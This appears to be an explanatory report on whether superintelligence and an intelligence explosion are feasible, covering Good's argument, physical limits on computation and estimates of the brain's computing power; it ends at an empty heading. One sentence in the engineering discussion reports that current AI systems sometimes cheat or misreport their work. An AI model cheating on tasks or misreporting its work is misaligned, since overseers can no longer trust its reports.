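# Are Superintelligence and the Technological Singularity Feasible? Limits of Computation, Human Cognition, Hardware and Software

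## What superintelligence, intelligence explosion and singularity mean

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is one way such a machine might arise. AI systems would take over the work of building better AI systems, each generation would speed up the next, and years of progress would fit into months. The technological singularity is an older and looser name for the upheaval that would follow. Writers often treat the three as one idea, but a person could consistently expect superintelligence to come from a century of slow human engineering, without an intelligence explosion.

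The subject was pure speculation for most of its history, but there is now some evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The group, which includes scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, considers an explosion possible but calls the evidence preliminary.

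### Good's inference

The core argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1966). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

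Part of Good's inference is true by definition, because a machine that beats everybody at everything also beats them at designing machines. The rest depends on repetition. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's explosion needs one system to build a second, the second to build a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the last. Good gave no reason why the steps should stay large or quick. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument into a more careful form.

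Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at writing novels or negotiating could still start the self-improvement loop. An intelligence explosion might therefore begin well before any system is superintelligent.

### How far above human, and in what way

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable the system must be. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Chalmers, who required a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Under the definition in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, the system only has to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Below, superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, though it need not know everything and may make mistakes.

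*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best at tasks whose parts they can work on at the same time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, though it is not necessarily faster.

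Whether quality is anything more than speed is open to question. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited time can carry out, step by step, any calculation that a computer can, so in principle a human could work through whatever a cleverer machine works through. But this might take many lifetimes, and the person would be following a method that somebody else had to find. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He called mere speed "weak superhumanity" and thought that most speculation went no further.

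The distinction between the forms matters because each requires different evidence. More chips clearly allow more copies of a system to run, but they may not make its thinking faster or deeper.

### Self-improvement and explosion

"Recursive self-improvement" has no single agreed meaning, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a note on the confusion. Some people use the phrase for any feedback in which AI systems help make better ones. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a system that develops its successor with no human help. Jack Clark of Anthropic has used it in both a "maximalist" sense, in which the machine designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" sense, meaning a compounding speed-up of the laboratories' work.

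Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon peter out. This report also uses the term broadly, for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. That settles very little, because what matters is how strong the feedback is, and better computer chips have long powered better chip-design tools.

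"Intelligence explosion" also has conflicting definitions, which can badly mislead readers because the same future could count as an explosion under one definition but not another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the less extreme case in which progress keeps speeding up although outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips for training, do not grow. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean that AI compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less.

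From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in the compression sense, which is better for asking about feasibility. An explosion that required infinite capability would be impossible because, as Chan and colleagues remark, some problems have to be solved in sequence and physical hardware can only operate so fast. Compression, however, could happen or fail to happen. At ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. The compression sense leaves it vague how many years of progress must fit into how many months, and Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test remains future work.

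An intelligence explosion requires acceleration that is both self-sustaining and large. If AI progress sped up by one per cent a decade with no new inputs, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but barely noticeable.

Most of the current attention goes to one variant, the software-driven intelligence explosion, in which all the acceleration comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues single it out because a company can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

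### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who quotes the remark, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whether it came from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology.

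Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. This definition does not require a particular growth curve, since a superintelligence that took fifty years to build would limit prediction in the same way. Vinge did expect a rapid runaway, however, and wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

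The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil treats the singularity as a stage in a trend. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he claims that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. He estimates that the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, and that the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years of progress at that pace. The singularity is the period when the curve of progress looks vertical to people whose minds technology has not enhanced, and Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, gives his date for the singularity as 2045.

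The point where an exponential curve seems to turn upwards, however, depends on the scale of the graph, because no particular point on the curve marks the start of rapid growth. So Kurzweil's singularity has to be a judgement about how much change people can absorb, and its date can't be read from the curve alone.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. Ord uses "singular growth" for a model in which capability does this at a definite date. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, suppose that AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and that each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed at which they work. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so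 computing speed passes any given level before that time is up.

Exponential growth has a finite value on every date, however steep it gets, so Kurzweil's trend contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil himself says that the growth rates stay finite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. When a model reaches infinity on a particular date, he takes this as a sign that the model must stop fitting the world before then, although it could first fit well over a very large range of capability.

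### Compute and efficiency

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. "Compute" means computing power, or the total amount of arithmetic a task uses. During training, developers adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside an AI system until it performs well. Inference means running the finished system, for instance to answer a question.

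Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a new method needs half the compute, efficiency has doubled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew roughly two and a half times a year. A software-driven explosion would have to come from such gains, since the chips stay the same.

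### Four senses of "feasible"

Superintelligence, such as a machine that thinks like a good scientist but a thousand times faster, can be called feasible in four senses. The idea contains no contradiction, the laws of physics allow it, a computer could do the work at a cost somebody could pay, or engineers can reach it from present technology. People often establish a point about one of these senses and then claim it about another.

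The idea of a machine that works like a good scientist, only faster, is coherent. Good scientists exist, and speeding one up introduces no contradiction. Some other imaginable machines are contradictory. If a machine had to answer every question with a true yes or no, and somebody asked it, "Will your answer to this question be no?", either reply would be false. This counts against an all-knowing machine, but not against one that works like a fast scientist, which can say that it does not know.

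A thousandfold speed-up looks modest in terms of physics. Kurzweil compares signals in mammalian brains, which travel at about a hundred metres per second, with signals in machines, which can approach the speed of light, a ratio of about three million to one. Bostrom said on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and philosophers, that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. But these are the speeds of components, and a thought takes many steps, each of which uses energy and moves data. They make a thousandfold speed-up plausible but do not prove that a whole mind could reach it.

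The rest of the world would not speed up either. To a scientist who thinks a thousand times faster, the week a cell culture needs to grow would feel like nineteen years. Thinking a thousand times faster would therefore speed up science by much less than a thousand times in any field that depends on slow experiments.

The computing power required is harder to judge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, systems used around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher-day, OpenAI could generate enough tokens for about twenty million researcher-days of work every day, with a range from two million to two hundred million. If a scientist working a thousand times faster uses a thousand researcher-days of compute per day,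 that would be enough for twenty thousand such scientists.

That conclusion has two problems. First, the estimate assumes that an AI system with expert ability would need no more compute to run than today's systems, but nobody knows whether that is true. Second, the easiest way to use spare compute is to run more AI scientists in parallel. Extra chips do not help much when each step of an argument depends on the one before; there, the machine has to take each step faster. Present chips may therefore be able to support a huge collective of ordinary-speed researchers but not a single very fast one.

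Whether engineers can build such a machine depends on what they know how to do, so the answer changes from year to year. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The same systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail outright, and OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot do some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can. Current systems therefore have some of a good scientist's abilities, but no one has yet shown a system that has them all. Law and politics also affect whether engineers can build such a machine, though they don't affect whether physics allows it.

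Each of these tests is stricter than the one before it. Anything engineers can build is free of contradiction, physically possible and affordable to someone, but many coherent things will never be built. Objections based on the earlier tests are therefore stronger. A proof that superintelligence is contradictory would rule it out permanently, while a shortage of chips or electricity might only delay it.

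### The premises

Good's inference, put in present-day terms, rests on four premises:

1. Machines can match human cognition, at least in the work that matters for AI research.
2. There is much room above the human level, in speed, in numbers or in quality of thought.
3. Machines with such abilities can improve AI, and do so better or faster than people.
4. The gains do not run out early, so that each improvement helps enough with the next.

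Superintelligence is possible in principle if machines can match human thought and intelligence can go far beyond the human level, whoever builds it and however long that takes. An intelligence explosion also depends on the premises about research. Cunningham and colleagues trace the gap in Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow to these premises: even a machine that designs better machines may not set off an explosion if ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are taken, or if the cycle of improvement has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

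## Physical limits on computation

Every computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics limit how fast it can calculate and how much it can remember. The premise that there is much room above the human level depends on how high these limits are. If they were low, no designer could build a superintelligence.

Four limits come up most often. In the formulas below, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *h* is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), ħ is *h* divided by 2π, and *c* is the speed of light. *T* is absolute temperature, *E* is energy, *m* is mass and *R* is radius.

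| Limit | What it bounds | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Heat from erasing one bit | *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K |
| Margolus–Levitin | Speed for a given energy | 4*E*/*h* | 6 × 10³³ changes of state per second per joule |
| Bremermann | Speed for a given mass | about *mc*²/*h* | 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram |
| Bekenstein | Information in a region | 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram per metre of radius |

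### The heat from erasing a bit

In the 1950s physicists tended to assume that every logical step in a computer must waste about *kT* of energy. Landauer (1994) writes in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* that this idea was wrong and came from "casual blackboard discussions". His 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, attributed the unavoidable heat to steps that discard information.

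When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the cell ends in the same state whether it held 0 or 1 before. The microscopic laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the difference between the two earlier states must persist in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. An AND gate also loses information, because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. A NOT gate loses none, because its input can always be inferred from its output, so there is no minimum amount of heat it must release.

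Experiments support both parts of this claim. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, made a one-bit memory from a single microscopic particle in a trap with two resting places. As they erased the bit more and more slowly, the average heat released settled at Landauer's value. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a similar test on tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory device. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reviews an experiment in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing anything and lost much less energy than *kT* ln 2.

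*Landauer's Principle* (2016), an entry in an online research notebook, calls the principle "somewhat disputed". The dispute can't weaken the case for superintelligence, because computers would face one fewer limit if the principle were false.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the temperature falls. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. On a warm planet, cooling a computer this far saves no energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much as the computer saves.

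### Energy, mass and speed

Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one state to another that a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty. Physicists used to calculate this minimum from the spread of the system's energy. That limit alone did not rule out very fast changes at low average energy, because a system with low average energy can still have a very wide energy spread.

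*The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, by Margolus and Levitin, proves that a quantum system needs at least *h*/4*E* to reach a fully distinct state, where *h* is Planck's constant and *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest level. A quantum state is a blend of energy levels, and each level behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The system reaches a fully distinct state when the hands, weighted by their shares in the blend, cancel out. Under this limit, one joule allows at most 6 × 10³³ flips per second between two states. The maximum is half that for a long sequence of states that are all fully distinct from one another, which is closer to what a computer does.

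Some laboratory systems reach the Margolus-Levitin bound, but ordinary devices should fall at least slightly short of it. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system can't reach the bound if it has a nonzero probability of being found in each of its possible states, and thermal noise puts most real devices in roughly that situation.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit*, Hans Bremermann had earlier combined Einstein's *E* = *mc*² with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and concluded that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but the Margolus–Levitin formula gives a similar limit of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ changes of state per second for the whole energy of a gram of matter.

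### Information in a region

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how many bits a region of finite size and energy can hold. Such a region has a finite number of distinguishable states because quantum uncertainty blurs distinctions that are too fine. The maximum number of bits grows with the energy multiplied by the radius. By this formula, a proton could hold up to 44 bits, according to *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a survey of the physics of very large computers.

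The bound is extremely loose at everyday sizes. A one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre has a radius of about 6 centimetres, so the formula gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. A more detailed count of the possible states of a kilogram of pure light in a litre gives only 2 × 10³¹ bits.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the limits in a well-known thought experiment in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000). He asked what the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do, and called it the "ultimate laptop".

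The speed of Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer is set by its energy. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which at 6 × 10³³ operations per second per joule gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated that laptops of his time performed about 10¹⁰. Splitting the computer into parallel parts doesn't change the total, because each part runs more slowly in proportion to its smaller share of the energy. The computer's memory is 2 × 10³¹ bits, the capacity of a litre of light.

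Nobody could build such a machine. To use all of its energy, it would have to turn all of its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The builder would have to contain this radiation in one litre, shield it from any outside disturbance, and control every part of it so that it went through the right sequence of states.

Errors limit the machine further, because it has to remove them as heat and its surface can only radiate so much. Lloyd calculates that it would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, about the total output of the sun.

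Lloyd points out that some existing quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy in their logic permits. They are slow because they leave nearly all of their energy unused in the mass of their atoms, not because of the bounds themselves.

Lloyd also considers a less extreme version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. According to Sandberg, faster switching would involve more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, so the material would begin to break up. The estimate of 10⁴⁰ makes sense only for a computer that erases almost no bits, and is far too optimistic for any machine that works as present computers do. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts.

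### Delay between parts

Large machines run into trouble long before they reach any of these bounds, partly because signals take time to cross the machine. Sandberg measures this problem as the ratio of a signal's crossing time to the time the system takes for one basic step. A brain is about 0.1 metres across and its fast signals travel at about 100 metres per second, so a signal crosses it in about a millisecond. He takes a neuron's basic step to last about a millisecond too, which makes the ratio about 1. These values are favourable to the brain, since *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives its internal delays as a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds.

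Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in one microsecond, and a signal in optical fibre, which travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, takes 1.5 microseconds. That is roughly a thousandth of the time a signal takes to cross the brain. But a processor that performs a billion steps per second completes 1,000 to 1,500 steps in that time. Signal delays are therefore much longer relative to processing speed in the data centre than in a brain.

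The same arithmetic limits the size of a very fast mind. If a machine works like a brain but runs a thousand times faster, each step takes a microsecond, and the machine can be up to 300 metres across before signal delays affect it more than they affect a brain. At a million times brain speed, the maximum is 30 centimetres. Speeding up a whole mind a millionfold would therefore require hardware far more compact than a data centre, or a way of thinking in which distant parts seldom have to communicate.

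Sandberg notes that the brain already uses the second option, with fast local circuits handling most perception and movement while slower processes supervise them. He suggests that a larger mind could add more such layers. Its highest level would think slowly, but lower levels would do most of its work.

### Heat and errors

Larger computers are also harder to cool. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, and the volume grows faster. Setting the heat produced equal to the heat radiated gives a maximum radius of 3σ*T*⁴/*P*, where *P* is the power released per cubic metre and σ is the constant in the law of thermal radiation. If a solid sphere of computing hardware releases one kilowatt per litre and can survive 1,000 K, it can have a radius of at most 17 centimetres. Pumped coolant and separate radiators raise the limit a great deal, but they take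 up space, which pushes the computing parts further apart and lengthens signal delays between them.

Even a machine that otherwise erases nothing must release some heat, because correcting an error turns any of several wrong states into the one right state, which discards information. Raising the energy barrier between 0 and 1 makes errors rarer, because the chance that heat flips a bit falls exponentially with the barrier's height. But cosmic rays and faulty parts cause errors at any temperature. A machine that takes in unpredictable information will also usually have to erase some of it eventually.

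Sandberg illustrates these trade-offs with imaginary machines. One, called Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second. To stay at 4 K, however, it could radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, which would limit it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures per second, or about one for every 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Wiring would also fill almost the whole sphere, leaving a layer only 1,350 metres thick for the processors.

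Sandberg's second machine, Uranos, is a swarm of computers around a star. Its collectors would catch most of the star's light, which could let it erase trillions of times as many bits per second as Zeus. But a message between two of its parts would take eleven minutes on average. Sandberg's examples suggest that no single layout gives both the best power and cooling and the shortest delays.

### How far present chips are from Landauer's limit

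An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI systems use. Suppose one draws 1,000 watts and performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on sixteen-bit numbers, figures of the right order of magnitude for mid-2020s chips. Each operation then uses 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

How far this is above Landauer's limit depends on how many bits an operation erases. The minimum assumption of one bit is unrealistic, since multiplying two sixteen-bit numbers and keeping only a sixteen-bit result erases about sixteen bits. A real chip also uses many logic gates for the multiplication, most of which discard information, so a thousand or more erasures may be a more realistic figure.

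| Bits erased per operation | Landauer minimum at 300 K | Actual energy as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 170 million |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 170,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules | 17,000 |

The need for reliability further reduces the room for improvement. The Landauer minimum applies to very slow erasure, but a fast chip needs signals well above thermal noise. With a barrier of 40*kT*, the exponential factor in the error rate is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary chips turn their signal energy into heat each time they switch. If each of a thousand erasures used 40*kT*, the chip in the example would be about 3,000 times above the resulting minimum, rather than 170 million. Engineers working with silicon will meet other obstacles before they close that gap.

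### Reversible computing

A computer that never discards information is not subject to Landauer's limit. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to convert any computation into this form. The machine records every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which undoes the record step by step instead of erasing it. Sandberg reports that such a method can run in time proportional to the original computation's, with a modest increase in memory.

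Reversible hardware must also run slowly to save energy. When a circuit moves a charge *Q* through a resistance *R* over a time *t*, it loses *Q*²*R*/*t* as heat. Taking ten times as long cuts the heat per step to a tenth. Since the circuit also takes a tenth as many steps per second, its power consumption falls to a hundredth. An engineer could run a hundred of these slow circuits on the power of one fast one and get ten times as much work out of them, if the work can be divided among them and there is money for a hundred times as much hardware. Reversible computing therefore suits a large collective of slow thinkers much better than a single very fast one.

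Prototype chips that reuse energy exist, but their savings are small so far. The British start-up Vaire has built a test chip with a resonator, a circuit that recovers energy from the logic and supplies it again. According to the trade publication eeNews Europe, the company deliberately kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire said early tests suggested it could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody had yet verified this independently. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports a smaller saving for the company's Ice River chip, about 30 per cent compared with a regular chip on the same computation.

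FirstPrinciples, a science website, cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain in efficiency and says that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A 30 per cent saving on simple circuits shows that a chip can recover some of its energy in practice, but it is weak evidence for a gain anywhere near 4,000-fold.

### Why growth must end, and how far off the end is

These limits rule out singular growth, since no computer can be infinitely fast. In Solomonoff's example, where the doubling time starts at two years and halves at each step, the twenty-fifth doubling would have to take less than four seconds. The fifty-ninth would have to take less time than light needs to cross a machine ten centimetres wide. By then computers would be only about 3 × 10¹⁷ times faster than at the start, so the pattern would break down well below Lloyd's maximum.

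Ordinary exponential growth must also end, but later. Lloyd estimated that at the historical pace of a doubling every two years, computers would take about 250 years to match his ultimate laptop. With a tenfold gain every year, they would take about 40. Building more machines would only delay the end of exponential growth. Nobody can collect matter from further away than light could have travelled, so the supply grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady exponential eventually exceeds that.

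Finite hardware also limits how much software can improve. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. For any task with a definite measure of success, one of those programs is at least as good as all the others. Once the machine is running that program, its performance on the task can't improve without a bigger machine.

Present technology is far from these physical limits. Even with a thousand erasures per operation and generous margins for noise, Landauer's limit allows chips thousands of times more efficient than the one in the example, and reversible designs could in principle go further. With a thousandfold improvement, the power needed to run a million AI workers could run a billion. But these limits can't be used to estimate how many operations a mind needs. The best evidence on that comes from the human brain.

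## What the human brain shows about the computation that intelligence needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and usually weighs between one and two kilograms. Because it is a physical object that produces human intelligence, physics must permit human intelligence in an object of that weight and power consumption. This argument is hard to dispute, but it does not establish whether a computer could do what a brain does, or how powerful that computer would have to be.

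### Whether computation is what matters

The argument from brains to computers also assumes that a brain behaves intelligently because of the way it processes information. The products of thought that matter for science are themselves information, so if a simulated mathematician found a proof, it would be a real proof. This is a reply to a sceptic who says that a simulated brain need not think, just as a simulated stomach digests no food.

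In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task a brain can. He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. This definition doesn't include consciousness, so a machine could perform all these tasks, including AI research, without any inner experience.

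Some evidence supports the premise. A process inside a brain cell can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry. Researchers have modelled a few circuits in this way. Carlsmith cites a 2007 model of part of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The model's builders reported that it predicted the region's output with about 95 per cent accuracy during a memory task. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to multiply, add and take logarithms, which a computer can do directly.

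These successes may not be typical, because researchers publish the cases where simple models work. Researchers also know much less about what most circuits deep in the brain are for. Some philosophers and physicists go further and deny that any computer could reproduce human thought.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's computation

Carlsmith wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted to find a number of FLOP per second that would be enough to do the brain's work. The minimum could be far lower, just as the number of bricks in an existing bridge is enough for a bridge but need not be the fewest possible. His own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives these ranges:

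| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons, and the cost of modelling each one | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Models of the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | An image classifier, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The most that 20 watts allows under the Landauer limit | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
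| Communication | Signal traffic in the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method. Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second.

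When a spike crosses a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. In the simplest model, this is one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover complications, such as the way the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds. Multiplying by the number of spikes that cross synapses each second gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A middle case of 10¹⁴ spikes per second at 10 FLOP each gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

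Simulating the brain also requires computing when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing need a few thousand FLOP per second per neuron, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic detailed one, needs about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, even the detailed model adds only about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

The estimate depends heavily on the firing rate, which many older estimates assumed to be 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a lower rate, mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. According to a 2003 analysis he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

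The functional method is less reliable. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina performs the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, synapses or something else. Together, these choices produce whole-brain estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred million. For an estimate based on the visual cortex, Carlsmith had to guess how much of it does work comparable to classifying images, and he calls his guesses "very made-up".

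The limit method gives a firm maximum only for machines that erase bits as ordinary chips do, and a brain might erase fewer bits for the same work. The communication method also has a problem, because it assumes that brains and supercomputers have the same ratio of data movement to calculation.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. The 1,000-watt accelerator in the earlier example performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could supply 10¹⁵ with half its capacity. Supplying 10²¹ would take 500,000 of these accelerators, which would draw 500 megawatts.

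Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes, far more than a single accelerator can hold. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### How complicated a single neuron is

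The mechanistic estimate would be too low if neurons did much more than add up their inputs. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev and colleagues, 2021) provides the most striking evidence that they do. The researchers simulated one type of cortical neuron in detail, including its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated neuron's output to the millisecond, and only networks with five to eight layers could do it. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

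Carlsmith calculated the computation required from an early version of the study. The large network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second to imitate one neuron, so imitating all 10¹¹ neurons in the brain would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

Much of that computation was due to the type of network used. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with components better suited to the job, including memory units that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, whereas the earlier network needed about 10 million. If each of those numbers requires one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the whole brain would need around 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. This is a thousandth of the earlier figure but still above Carlsmith's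 range.

Human neurons may be harder to imitate than those of laboratory animals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) compares networks trained on simulated human and rat neurons. At every depth tested, the networks predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron. The authors attribute this to the human neuron's larger, more complex dendrites and the stronger effects of its NMDA receptors.

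All of this evidence concerns the computation needed to imitate a neuron exactly, which may be much more than is needed to do the neuron's job. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. If the brain's work depends on average firing rates and tolerates noise, most of the detail in these models is unnecessary.

### Ten bits per second

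The brain outputs far less information than the senses take in. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks as different as typing, perception and memory, and found that people perform them at about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much a person's choices reduce uncertainty about the outcome each second. Someone who types ten characters of English a second, for example, produces about 10 bits per second, because earlier letters make most of the next ones fairly predictable. The senses take in around 10⁹ bits per second.

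*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the figure fits deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. Speech also conveys information somewhat faster, at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

The brain may do a lot of computation even though its output is slow. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then make a move that takes five bits to describe. The low rate is better evidence of a limit on communication. People can pass on what they know only at tens of bits per second, so teaching somebody a profession takes years. A machine that could exchange its knowledge directly would not have this limit.

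### A lifetime of learning

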